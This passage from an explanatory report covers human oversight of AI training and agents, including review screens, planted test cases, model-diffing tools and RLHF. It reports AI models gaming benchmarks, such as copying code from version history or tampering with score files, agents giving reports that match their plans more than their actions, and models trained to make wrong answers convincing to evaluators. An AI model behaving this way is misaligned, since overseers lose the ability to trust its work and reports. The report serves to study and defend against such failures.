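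The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. The others were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's braking on, and installed a camera that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

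Uber's arrangement was a switch in Baum and Laux's sense, because the car kept going unless somebody intervened. A self-play run works the same way if candidates take over after six hours unless a reviewer objects. If the screener also withholds uncertain warnings to avoid false alarms, it creates the same problem as Uber's one-second delay. It would be safer for the run to pause whenever the screener's result is uncertain and nobody has responded. Each protection that Uber removed also made safety depend more on the operator, and a company should be suspicious if the same reviewer is the backup for several safeguards.

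### What approval rates can show

The approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests was 97%, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. Approval rates alone can't show whether people read the requests, although they are often cited as proof that nobody does. If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, but so does somebody who refuses 3% at random and catches almost nothing. Similarly, the rate could have risen because people had become careless or because the agent was proposing fewer bad commands.

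Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything by reflex, although people can also reject a plan as a matter of taste. However, the approval rate counts only the requests that people saw, and about 62% of users had at some point turned approvals off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.

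The planted commands are better evidence because the right answer is known. Testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers would have added almost nothing as a backup to the classifier, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed (about 5%).

Anthropic was arguing for its own feature, and obviously dangerous commands are a fairly easy test for a classifier that has a list of dangerous things to block. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic described that version as arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment shows how people behave when requests arrive by the dozen, but not how well they would do with three a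 day and time to investigate each.

### Rules that require a person

If reviewers are this unreliable, requiring human review may do harm. Ben Green makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. The policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that they mostly can't, so the requirement provides little protection. It also makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial system, since a person supposedly has the last word. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on that person rather than on the officials who chose the system or the vendor who built it. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all, then show with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say. Passi and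 Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that a human in the loop is not enough for AI agents.

The Uber case fits Green's account of blame quite well. One reply to Green is that an imperfect reviewer can still be worth having. The reviewers in the rare-case example caught 14 of 20 bad candidates, and nobody would be better off without them. But this defence works only if a company knows how often its reviewers miss errors, and Green objects that institutions rely on human oversight without finding out. Privacy law already tries to rule out token reviewers. According to the World Economic Forum's essay, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires anyone who reviews an important automated decision to have the authority to overrule it and the knowledge to judge it.

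Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. An overseer needs to pay attention, track what the agent is doing, judge critically and know the subject. People who delegate their work to agents practise all of this less. They also take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will follow its plan, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. If developers then train the agent on people's approvals, careless approvals may teach it to produce work that is easy to approve.

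Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that search engines return results for users to evaluate, while agents take actions that users must authorise as they happen. Agents are also changing faster than people can adjust. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that explanations can be wrong or lead reviewers to form an opinion too early, and that no interface eliminates the fatigue of a long session. The third is that well-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this has not been demonstrated and that current rules require oversight anyway.

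Delegating work to AI agents probably does put people's skills at risk, but the evidence about agents in particular is still thin. It includes developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Delegating a task takes away practice at doing it, but reviewing can itself be practice. A person who reads self-play programs closely for an hour a day might get better at spotting tricks. Self-play hasn't taken practice away from her, because nobody wrote 4 million programs by hand before. The skill she is most likely to lose is the programming she has stopped doing in the rest of her job.

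The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a central protection, the opposite of Green's approach. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, though Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions don't prevent it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

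As originally passed, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and a year later to AI built into products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act generally exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, so Article 14 does not require anyone to review a self-play round. Article 14 would matter to the company in the 50-round example if the company sold the finished model as part of a hiring system, for instance. Even then, the company could satisfy much of the article with a capable person, a clear display and a stop button, and still not know how often that person catches mistakes.

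### What helps

Several obvious remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets have worked poorly in the laboratory, including several listed in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help, and making them wait before answering did not eliminate this tendency. Filming them helped them find more targets overall, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones.

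Planting known bad cases works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among shapes resembling an L. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a T. In one part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 displays in which a T was much more common, and revealed the answer after each. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, whether the extra ones came as a block or were scattered throughout. False alarms stayed very low. The students also took about a quarter of a second longer to decide that a display had no T, which suggests that they searched more thoroughly.

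The planted cases have to resemble the real ones. When the students had two kinds of target to find, planting mostly one kind helped mainly with that kind. If a company plants only programs that delete their tests, its reviewers probably won't get better at noticing altered score files. Planting can also increase false alarms. Of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they had this side effect, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

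In the 50-round example, the company could replace 12 of the 120 attempts a reviewer reads each round with faulty ones it has prepared. Reading these takes 24 minutes per round, at two minutes each, and the full run yields 600 cases with known answers. The company would learn its reviewers' miss rate and whether it rises towards the end of a shift. It must keep the planted attempts out of the training data and tell the reviewer about each one after she has judged it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case could trigger a break or a change of task. They also warn that such records are a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could turn into performance ratings.

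Changing the question reviewers answer may also help. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that looked most like a target instead of saying whether a target was present. The tendency to miss rare targets disappeared. The method is useless at an airport because it flags an item in every bag, and when another team then asked people whether the item they had picked was a real target, the misses returned. Flagging harmless items is much less of a problem in self-play. A reviewer could pick the three most suspicious attempts out of 120, and hidden tests or a colleague could determine whether anything is wrong with them.

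A second reviewer seems an obvious safeguard, but what it achieves depends on how the company combines the two opinions. Take the same 1,000 candidates as before, and assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently:

| Rule | Bad candidates caught, out of 20 | Good candidates rejected, out of 980 | Rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 14 | 49 | 22% |
| Two reviewers, either can reject | 18.2 | 95.6 | 16% |
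| Two reviewers, both must reject | 9.8 | 2.5 | 80% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before rejecting a candidate makes the rejections look much more reliable but lets half of the bad candidates through. Either reviewer should be able to stop a release that could do serious harm. Real reviewers will do worse than the table suggests, because they see the same evidence and each may count on the other to be careful. Experiments have had conflicting results on whether a second searcher reduces misses of rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases was no more sensitive than double screening, so a company can't assume that planted cases will replace a second reviewer. If it uses two reviewers, each should record a decision before seeing the other's.

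Rotating reviewers and limiting their hours should help with fading attention. After the crash, Uber capped time in the driver's seat at four hours per shift. But Anthropic's test suggests that rotation can achieve little by itself. If it had kept every tester as alert as at the start of a session, they would have caught about 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%. The company would gain more by sending people far fewer requests.

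Rest doesn't restore lost skill, so this problem needs a different remedy. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, and the World Economic Forum's essay compares this to pilots regularly flying without autopilot. In the example, two reviewers could each spend half an hour a day solving a few of the proposer's tasks by hand, or judging attempts without the screener's help. That would take about 12 of the 200 reviewer-hours. Neither source tests whether this practice preserves the ability to review, and the Polish study measured a loss of skill but didn't test a remedy. The company could find out by tracking the results of the practice for a year. A reviewer whose unaided catch rate is falling needs more practice, even if her work with the screener looks as good as ever.

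## Designing the review screen and its controls

Practice and shorter shifts help a reviewer only if her screen shows her the information she needs to judge a candidate. For each new candidate, she has to work out what has changed since the version it would replace, whether the change matters, and what she can do about it. A screen with a single score and two buttons gives her little help with this.

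*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the overseer's job into five conditions. To monitor, she needs the right information to be available, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority and skill to act, and a suitable action has to be feasible at the time. Oversight fails if any one of these conditions is not met. For example, if a candidate overwrites its score file and the evidence is on page 40 of a log, the information is available but she will probably never notice it.

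Most of the evidence on how to meet these conditions comes from studies of people reviewing game-playing programs, web agents and chatbots. None of the experiments below involved people reviewing a language model's self-play.

### Selecting moments from games

The simplest way to show a change is to give the old and new versions of the model the same tasks and put their attempts side by side. The company in the 50-round example can use its fixed set of 500 tasks, with 8 attempts at each. But reading all 4,000 pairs at four minutes a pair would take the reviewer 267 hours, so software has to choose which ones she sees.

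Researchers first studied this kind of selection with programs that play video games. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used a version of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. The program estimates how many points it will eventually earn after each possible move, and HIGHLIGHTS uses these estimates to find the moments when the choice matters:

importance = estimated value of the best move − estimated value of the worst move

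If one turn has a predicted score of 900 points and another, which leads into a ghost, has a predicted score of 100, the importance is 800. In a corridor where both directions have predicted scores of about 500, the importance is close to zero. The viewer sees five clips of 40 game steps, each around a highly ranked moment.

Forty people watched clips of two programs at a time and chose one to play on their behalf. When HIGHLIGHTS selected the clips, the odds of choosing the better program were about 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Clips from the start of play misled people badly in one comparison, apparently because the best program took more risks early on. In a second study, with 48 people, a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoided similar clips helped further with the hardest comparison.

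People's confidence did not reliably follow their accuracy. In one comparison, they were much more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short selection don't realise what it leaves out.

HIGHLIGHTS can also hide a policy's blind spots because it relies on the policy's own value estimates. If the policy has not learned to recognize a danger, it will give the safe move and the fatal one similar values, and HIGHLIGHTS will skip that moment. KataGo did not detect the threat to its ring of stones until too late, so a HIGHLIGHTS summary would probably have left out the moves that lost those games.

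Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, looked instead for moments when two programs would act differently. Their method, DISAGREEMENTS, works like this:

1. One program plays while the software asks the other, at every step, what it would do.
2. When the answers differ, the second program branches off and plays its own way for a few steps.
3. The software compares the positions the two programs reach, using both programs' estimates, and ranks the disagreement by the gap between them.
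4. The programs swap roles and the process repeats.
5. The viewer sees the top-ranked disagreements, with both programs on the screen at once.

The ranking removes trivial disagreements, such as whether to overtake a car on the left or the right when both lead to the same position.

In one study, 74 people tried to pick the better player of Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. In all three comparisons, those who saw disagreements chose correctly more often than those who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS clips. The HIGHLIGHTS viewers tended to distrust the best player, apparently because it hopped between logs in one clip and looked indecisive.

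A second study, in which 45 people judged the priorities of driving programs, had mixed results. The disagreement clips did better in one comparison, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show one of the cars only in the bottom lane. In another, they seem to have misled people. A program trained to keep its distance had an empty lane ahead, so it drove fast and looked inconsiderate. With only five clips, one coincidence can sway people's judgment, so the screen should show how often the behaviour in each clip occurs.

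Branching would suit self-play in a sandbox, because software can copy the whole environment at any step and let two versions continue from there. Two language models rarely write the same sentence, so the software should ignore wording and compare the files they open and the commands they run. It should also show how each version earned its reward. Septon, Amitai and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, found that people understood an agent's preferences better when they saw contrasting clips together with a breakdown of its reward than when they saw either alone.

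A display that shows only disagreements hides what the two versions have in common. If the current version and the candidate both tamper with the score file, their attempts will match. The company should therefore compare each candidate with round 0 as well as with the version it would replace.

### Comparing language models

Unlike a few seconds of play, a few lines from a long coding attempt often need a lot of context to make sense. Newer methods therefore search for patterns across thousands of answers or actions.

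In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another language model listed the differences between the two answers to each prompt, and software grouped similar differences. A model then turned each group into one claim about how the two models differ, and the researchers tested the claims on 500 new prompts.

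The method worked on a model trained on risky financial advice. It produced the claim that this model gives harmful advice, which applied to only 3.4% of the fresh prompts but pointed to the right model every time. It also found that the model's answers had shrunk from 496 tokens (pieces of words) to 68. The method was less successful on a second model, which the researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman. It found only that this model's answers were shorter and poorer, which were real side effects of the training. The assumption never showed in its answers to these prompts, so no comparison of the answers could have found it.

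*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares the actions taken in different groups of attempts. A language model describes each action in two short lines, leaving out the names of files and projects, so that a search for a function is described the same way in any project. Software places similar descriptions close together on a map and colours the regions where one group's actions are denser than the others'. The reviewer clicks on a coloured region, reads the actions themselves, and decides whether anything is wrong.

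With this tool, the researchers found that models tested on Commit0, a coding benchmark, could copy the original code from the project's version history instead of writing their own. After the maintainers removed the history, five models' scores fell, one from 50.0% to 18.8%. An AI screener could easily have missed this flaw. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 the same trick on another benchmark, it called the command that reads the history a routine step and recognised the problem only after they explained it.

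The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating.

| Benchmark | In Hodoscope's order | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

These are large savings, though the test measured how quickly a reviewer finds one known problem, not how many problems she misses. The tool also needs a comparison group, and it helps less if a behaviour is equally common in both groups or too rare to form a cluster. Round 0 would be a good comparison group for self-play, because a trick the policy learned during the run should be much less common there.

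Some tendencies do not show in a model's answers. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the old and new models over ordinary web text and record which next words the new one favours more than the old one. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes may give "cake" more weight even in unrelated text. In a test on models with planted biases, one pass turned up words related to about a third of the biases. These words only hint at behaviour, however, and some come from accidents of the training data. The cake model also favoured fragments in capital letters, because its training documents had headings in capitals.

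Researchers can also compare the models' internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes tools that break this activity into features and look for ones that training has introduced. The tools can create some of the apparent differences between models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial example, with known features, in which a difference between two models appeared under one set of conditions and vanished under another. A company could treat such a difference as a reason to run a test, but it would be weak grounds for rejecting a candidate.

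With so many ways to find differences, the screen needs a rule for which ones to show first. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change that exceeds a threshold that depends on the measure and on what people use the model for. Its formula compares each version with the previous one, so the company would still need its separate limit on total change since round 0.

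### Explanations and confidence scores

Explanations ought to help a reviewer decide whether a change matters, but they often make people more confident without making them more accurate.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. The first study used the agent's existing display, a long list of steps with summaries in between. Participants working with the agent got one of nine attempts wrong on the easiest task and ten of twelve on the hardest. One participant believed a log entry that three items had been added to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two.

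The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary based on what the task required. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, people found errors faster with this display, but their final decisions were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

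Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the results suggest showing the requirements before the explanation of how the candidate met them. For a coding task, the screen could list each requirement with the test that checks it and mark the requirements that no test covers.

A better display does help people find facts. In a study of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for following long agent runs, eight people answered 93% of questions about the runs correctly with it and 80% with an ordinary dashboard. Looking up what an agent did is easier than judging whether it should have done it, which may be why the gain was clearer here.

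Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which display works. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a new kind of summary helped 20 people better understand how a team of agents coordinated, but they showed little preference for it. A company should instead measure what reviewers can do with a display. In a useful test from *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), people see a summary and then predict what the agent will do in situations the summary left out.

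Confidence scores have had mixed results too. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that they helped people judge when to trust an AI, but that this was not enough to improve people's decisions. A low score gives a reviewer reason to rely on her own judgement, which helps only if she has knowledge the AI lacks. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

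### Critics and debates

An AI critic gives the reviewer specific faults to check, which should be more useful than a general verdict. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier experiments found that AI-written critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and code, but critics sometimes invent problems. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes the record as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. However, the original study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), found that these teams reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did alone.

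In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this format with questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. It accounted for the judges' prior beliefs, since a judge who already knows the answer will be right however poor the debate is. People corrected mistaken judgements after a debate, while weaker AI models acting as judges did not.

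*Confirmation bias* (2025), however, found in two studies that the forms of assistance it tested gave people no overall advantage over simply questioning the model they were evaluating. Both results can be right, because a debate may improve on a person's first opinion and still add little to what she could learn by asking questions. The company could therefore start with a box where the reviewer can question a critic, and add debates only if they help her catch more planted faults.

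*Human-AI Complementarity* also notes that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Self-play meets this condition, since the debaters could draw on all 80,000 attempts in a round, while the reviewer has time for only 120. The debaters should not be copies of the candidate, though, or they may overlook the same faults.

### Judging before seeing advice

A critique can also pull different reviewers towards the same opinion. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small study in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but we would expect a narrower range if the critique had anchored people's judgement. A company that shows two reviewers the same critique may not get two independent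 opinions.

One way to reduce overreliance on an AI is to make people decide first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to ask for it or wait for it. People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a company that uses such designs should expect its reviewers to complain.

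Herrmann (2025), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, likewise recommends that employees consider their own decision before they look at the AI's. If the screen records both the first judgement and the final one, the company can also find out whether the critic helps. Suppose a reviewer catches 300 of the run's 600 planted faults on her own and 345 after reading the critic's comments. She might have gained 75 faults that the critic pointed out and lost 30 that she had caught but dropped because the critic reported no problem. A company that measured only agreement would count all 105 changes as successes, even though 30 of them made her decision worse.

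### Keeping the candidate's own account separate

A coding agent usually ends its work with a message about what it has done, and a busy reviewer may read little else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with automatic logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the types of action. The messages were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction.

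A summary has to leave some actions out, or it would be as long as the log. A more troubling problem is that when agents departed from their stated plans, they tended to report something closer to the plan than to what they had done. A reviewer who compares the plan with the report could therefore find that they match and wrongly conclude that the work went as planned.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often the reports made false claims, but gave up after checking the AI model that marked the claims. People read 99 of the claims and judged that the log did not support 63 of them. The model had accepted 37 of those 63. A company that uses AI to check reports against logs could have the same problem, so it should test the checker on claims that people have already marked.

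The screen should put evidence from sources other than the candidate in one panel and the candidate's account in another. The first panel would contain the commands the sandbox recorded, the files that changed, the results of hidden tests and the log of blocked attempts. Software should always list destructive commands there, however short the summary. Such commands made up only 0.3% of the actions in the coding sessions, so they would take up little space. The candidate's account can still help reviewers decide where to look, and a mismatch between the panels is worth investigating.

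### What each control does

After judging the change, the reviewer needs more options than approving or rejecting it. With only those two, she has to either ignore a vague suspicion or throw away six hours of training because of it.

| Control | What it does | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Makes the candidate the starting point for training, or releases it | One reviewer for training, two for a release |
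| Reject | Keeps the current version | Any reviewer |
| Hold | Stops anyone from training on or releasing the candidate until somebody decides | Any reviewer |
| Ask for a test | Runs a named test and sends her the result | Any reviewer |
| Narrow the change | Accepts the candidate with limits, such as two more rounds of training but no release | The engineer in charge |
| Stop | Ends all attempts at once and keeps their files for investigation | Anyone on duty |
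| Roll back | Restores an earlier version with its task store, judge and settings | The engineer in charge |

Herrmann distinguishes an intervention, which changes a process temporarily, from an emergency stop and from a permanent change to the system. In one of his examples, truck drivers sometimes switch off the automatic brake when cars cut in ahead of them, then forget to switch it on again. He proposes a button that suspends automatic braking for a set time, with a signal when it resumes. He also notes that people avoid emergency stops if restarting is expensive. The company should make it easy to resume a run after a hold so that reviewers are less reluctant to use one.

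However, the hold should not expire on a timer like the truck's, which makes the truck safer by restoring the brake. Expiry would return the held candidate to training and remove a protection. The hold should trigger reminders as time passes and end only when somebody decides.

Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they take, from a simple pause to changes that affect several connected processes. Holding a candidate would be near the bottom. Narrowing a change is harder because the engineer has to predict how the limits will affect later rounds. He derived the levels from theory, not experiments, and he notes that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind to test. His advice on repeated interventions is still sensible. If reviewers hold five candidates in a row for the same reason, the company should fix the reward or the environment instead of relying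 on reviewers to keep catching the problem.

### Silence, authority and records

The screen also has to state what will happen if nobody answers. The right default depends on the harm that waiting would cause or prevent:

- If a candidate meets every limit and the question is only whether to continue training, the run can continue for up to two more rounds.
- If a candidate crosses a limit or a test fails to run, training pauses.
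- If the question is whether to release a candidate, customers keep the current version.
- If the model may have reached real customer data, the run stops before anyone is asked.

Gaube and colleagues separate three layers of oversight. People in the real-time layer correct individual outputs, those in the systemic layer redesign or retrain the system, and those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. In the 50-round example, the reviewer on duty could fill the first role, the engineer in charge of the run the second, and someone outside the training team the third. A reviewer who finds a flaw in the reward can hold the candidate, but she also needs a way to report the flaw to the engineer, who can change the formula.

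The researchers turned their framework into a template for recording who monitors what, who can intervene and how. When they applied it to an AI hiring system, they noticed that two people shared responsibility for overseeing it and that each might leave the job to the other. The company should therefore name one person for each decision, plus a deputy, even if a release needs two approvals. No one has yet tested whether the template prevents harm, but recording this information takes little effort.

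Reviewers can also have formal authority that they are unable to use in practice. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A reviewer with a stop button may still hesitate to press it if her manager complains about every delay, so Herrmann argues that organisations have to encourage and support people who intervene.

For each decision, the system should record the exact version of the candidate, the evidence shown on the screen, which parts the reviewer opened, her first and final judgements, and her reason. It also has to distinguish an approval from a deadline that passed without an answer. Otherwise, an engineer who reads the record later may believe that a person checked a candidate that nobody opened.

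### A screen for the round-24 candidate

Here is how the screen might look for one candidate in the 50-round example. All the figures are invented.

| Field | What the reviewer sees | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and default | Continue training from version 24? If nobody answers, training can continue for two rounds. This does not approve a release. | She knows what her answer will do and what silence will do |
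| Changes by people | No change to the reward, tests or software since round 21 | A new rule could explain a new score |
| Safety limits | Refuses 371 of 400 harmful requests; version 23 refused 373 and version 0 refused 380. The limit is 360. | The comparison with version 0 shows slow losses |
| Fixed tasks | Average score 0.60, up from 0.58; clearly better on 31 tasks and clearly worse on 19 | An average can hide lost abilities |
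| Largest change in behaviour | Reads the test file before writing code in 19% of attempts, up from 11% in version 23 and 2% in version 0, with three matched pairs to open | She sees how common the habit is as well as examples |
| Blocked actions | 14 attempts to write outside the permitted folder, up from 3 | The sandbox hides these attempts from the results |
| Sample to judge | 30 random attempts and 60 flagged ones, in mixed order and without the screener's verdicts | She forms her own opinion first |
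| Critic's comments | Six suspected faults, each linked to a line of code; a test has confirmed four. They open after she records her first judgement. | She can check each claim, and invented ones stand out |
| Candidate's own account | Closed at first. It mentions the test file in 40 of the 760 attempts that read it. | She can compare it with the log |
| Not tested | Tasks that take more than an hour; languages other than Python | A missing test should not look like a passed one |
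| Controls | The seven controls, with the cost of each; rolling back to version 22 would lose 12 hours of training | She can weigh the cost of acting |
| Record | Her name, judgements and reason, and the version's digital fingerprint | Others can check the decision later |

The reviewer has four hours. Reading 90 attempts takes three of them, which leaves an hour for everything else. She could read 30 more attempts if she spent that hour reading too.

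The policy may be reading the test file to find out what the program should do, as a good programmer would, or to copy the expected outputs. The three pairs don't show which, so she holds the candidate and asks for a test in which the file is unavailable. If the score drops only from 0.60 to 0.59, the habit is mostly harmless. A drop to 0.45 would suggest that the policy depends on the file, and she would then reject the candidate and ask the engineer in charge to hide the tests.

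The same screen could miss the fault that Roesner and Kohno planted in their coding agents. Suppose by round 9 the policy has likewise learned, from a practice server in the sandbox, to skip the certificate check on web connections. None of the 500 fixed tasks involves a web connection, so the matched attempts look normal and the programs pass their tests. The refusal score doesn't measure certificate checks. If one attempt in 1,000 makes a web connection, a random sample of 30 has about a 3% chance of including one, and 80 such attempts among 80,000 may be too few to form a visible cluster on a map of the round.

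The "Not tested" field doesn't help either, because nobody has thought to list secure connections as a kind of task. Every number on the screen is correct, and a careful reviewer would approve the candidate. If it reaches customers, some of the programs it writes will be insecure. Once somebody discovers the fault, the company can add a few connection tasks to the fixed set, and the screen will show the problem in later candidates.

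## When training teaches the policy to pass review

The certificate fault got past the review screen because nobody had thought to test web connections. Nothing in the training had rewarded the policy for making the fault hard to see. A company can accidentally create such a reward if it trains the policy on reviewers' verdicts, because the policy then learns from the reviewers' mistakes as well as their good judgements. Most of the evidence for this comes from language models and robots that learned from human or automatic scores, not from self-play.

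### One verdict, two uses

*Judging review* determines what happens to an existing attempt or candidate, such as whether it is released. *Training review* also changes the policy, because somebody turns the verdict into a reward, a label for a trained judge, or a correction for the policy to copy. The reviewer reads the same program and clicks the same button either way, so she may not know which kind of review she is doing.

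In the 50-round example, she can read 120 attempts per round, or 6,000 over the run. If the company only files her marks, a wrong one affects a single record. If it trains the judge on them, they influence the scores of all 4 million attempts. Her careless slips will largely cancel out, because some are too harsh and others too lenient, but a consistent mistake won't. If she tends to mark longer programs too generously, the judge will learn to do the same, and the policy will learn to write longer programs.

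### How approval can reward looking right

Suppose a reviewer approves every correct program and some of the wrong ones. If *c* is the share of programs that are correct and *f* is the share of wrong programs she approves, then:

approval rate = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

If 60% of programs are correct and the reviewer approves all of those plus 30% of the wrong ones, her approval rate is 72%. A policy rewarded for approval could raise this to 80% by getting 71% of its programs right. It could also reach 80% without solving any more tasks, by making its wrong programs convincing enough that she approves half of them. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will favour whichever is easier to learn. Training can therefore make wrong programs more convincing without the policy or anyone else intending to deceive her.

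Convincing failures are most valuable to a policy that fails often. If 95% of its programs were correct, the same change in *f* would add only one point to the approval rate. In self-play, though, a policy tends to keep failing often even as it improves. R-Few's proposer, for example, gets the most reward when the solver succeeds half the time, so the tasks get harder as the solver gets better. These failures do little harm if a Python interpreter marks the answers, because it passes very few wrong ones. But if a person or a trained judge marks them, convincing failures stay valuable throughout the run.

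### The robot hand

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave an early example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained policies without a programmed reward. People compared pairs of short clips of a policy's behaviour. A reward model learned to predict which clip people would prefer, and the policy trained on those predictions. This worked for Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some new behaviours.

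OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved in front of it, which looked like a grasp on camera. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the image to help people judge depth.

OpenAI's account includes no error rates, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. But it is a clear example of a failure that more effort would not have prevented, because the evaluators were looking straight at the hand and the picture did not contain the information they needed.

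### The 2024 study and the dispute about it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the same thing happens to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of training review, uses a reward model much as Christiano and colleagues did.

In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct. The students could write their own tests and run the program. For each task, the evaluators judged the answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

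The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model based on ratings of similar arguments and once with one based on people's general preferences between chatbots. They did not have enough human ratings for the programming task. They had noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so they imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

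| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after | Share of all verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

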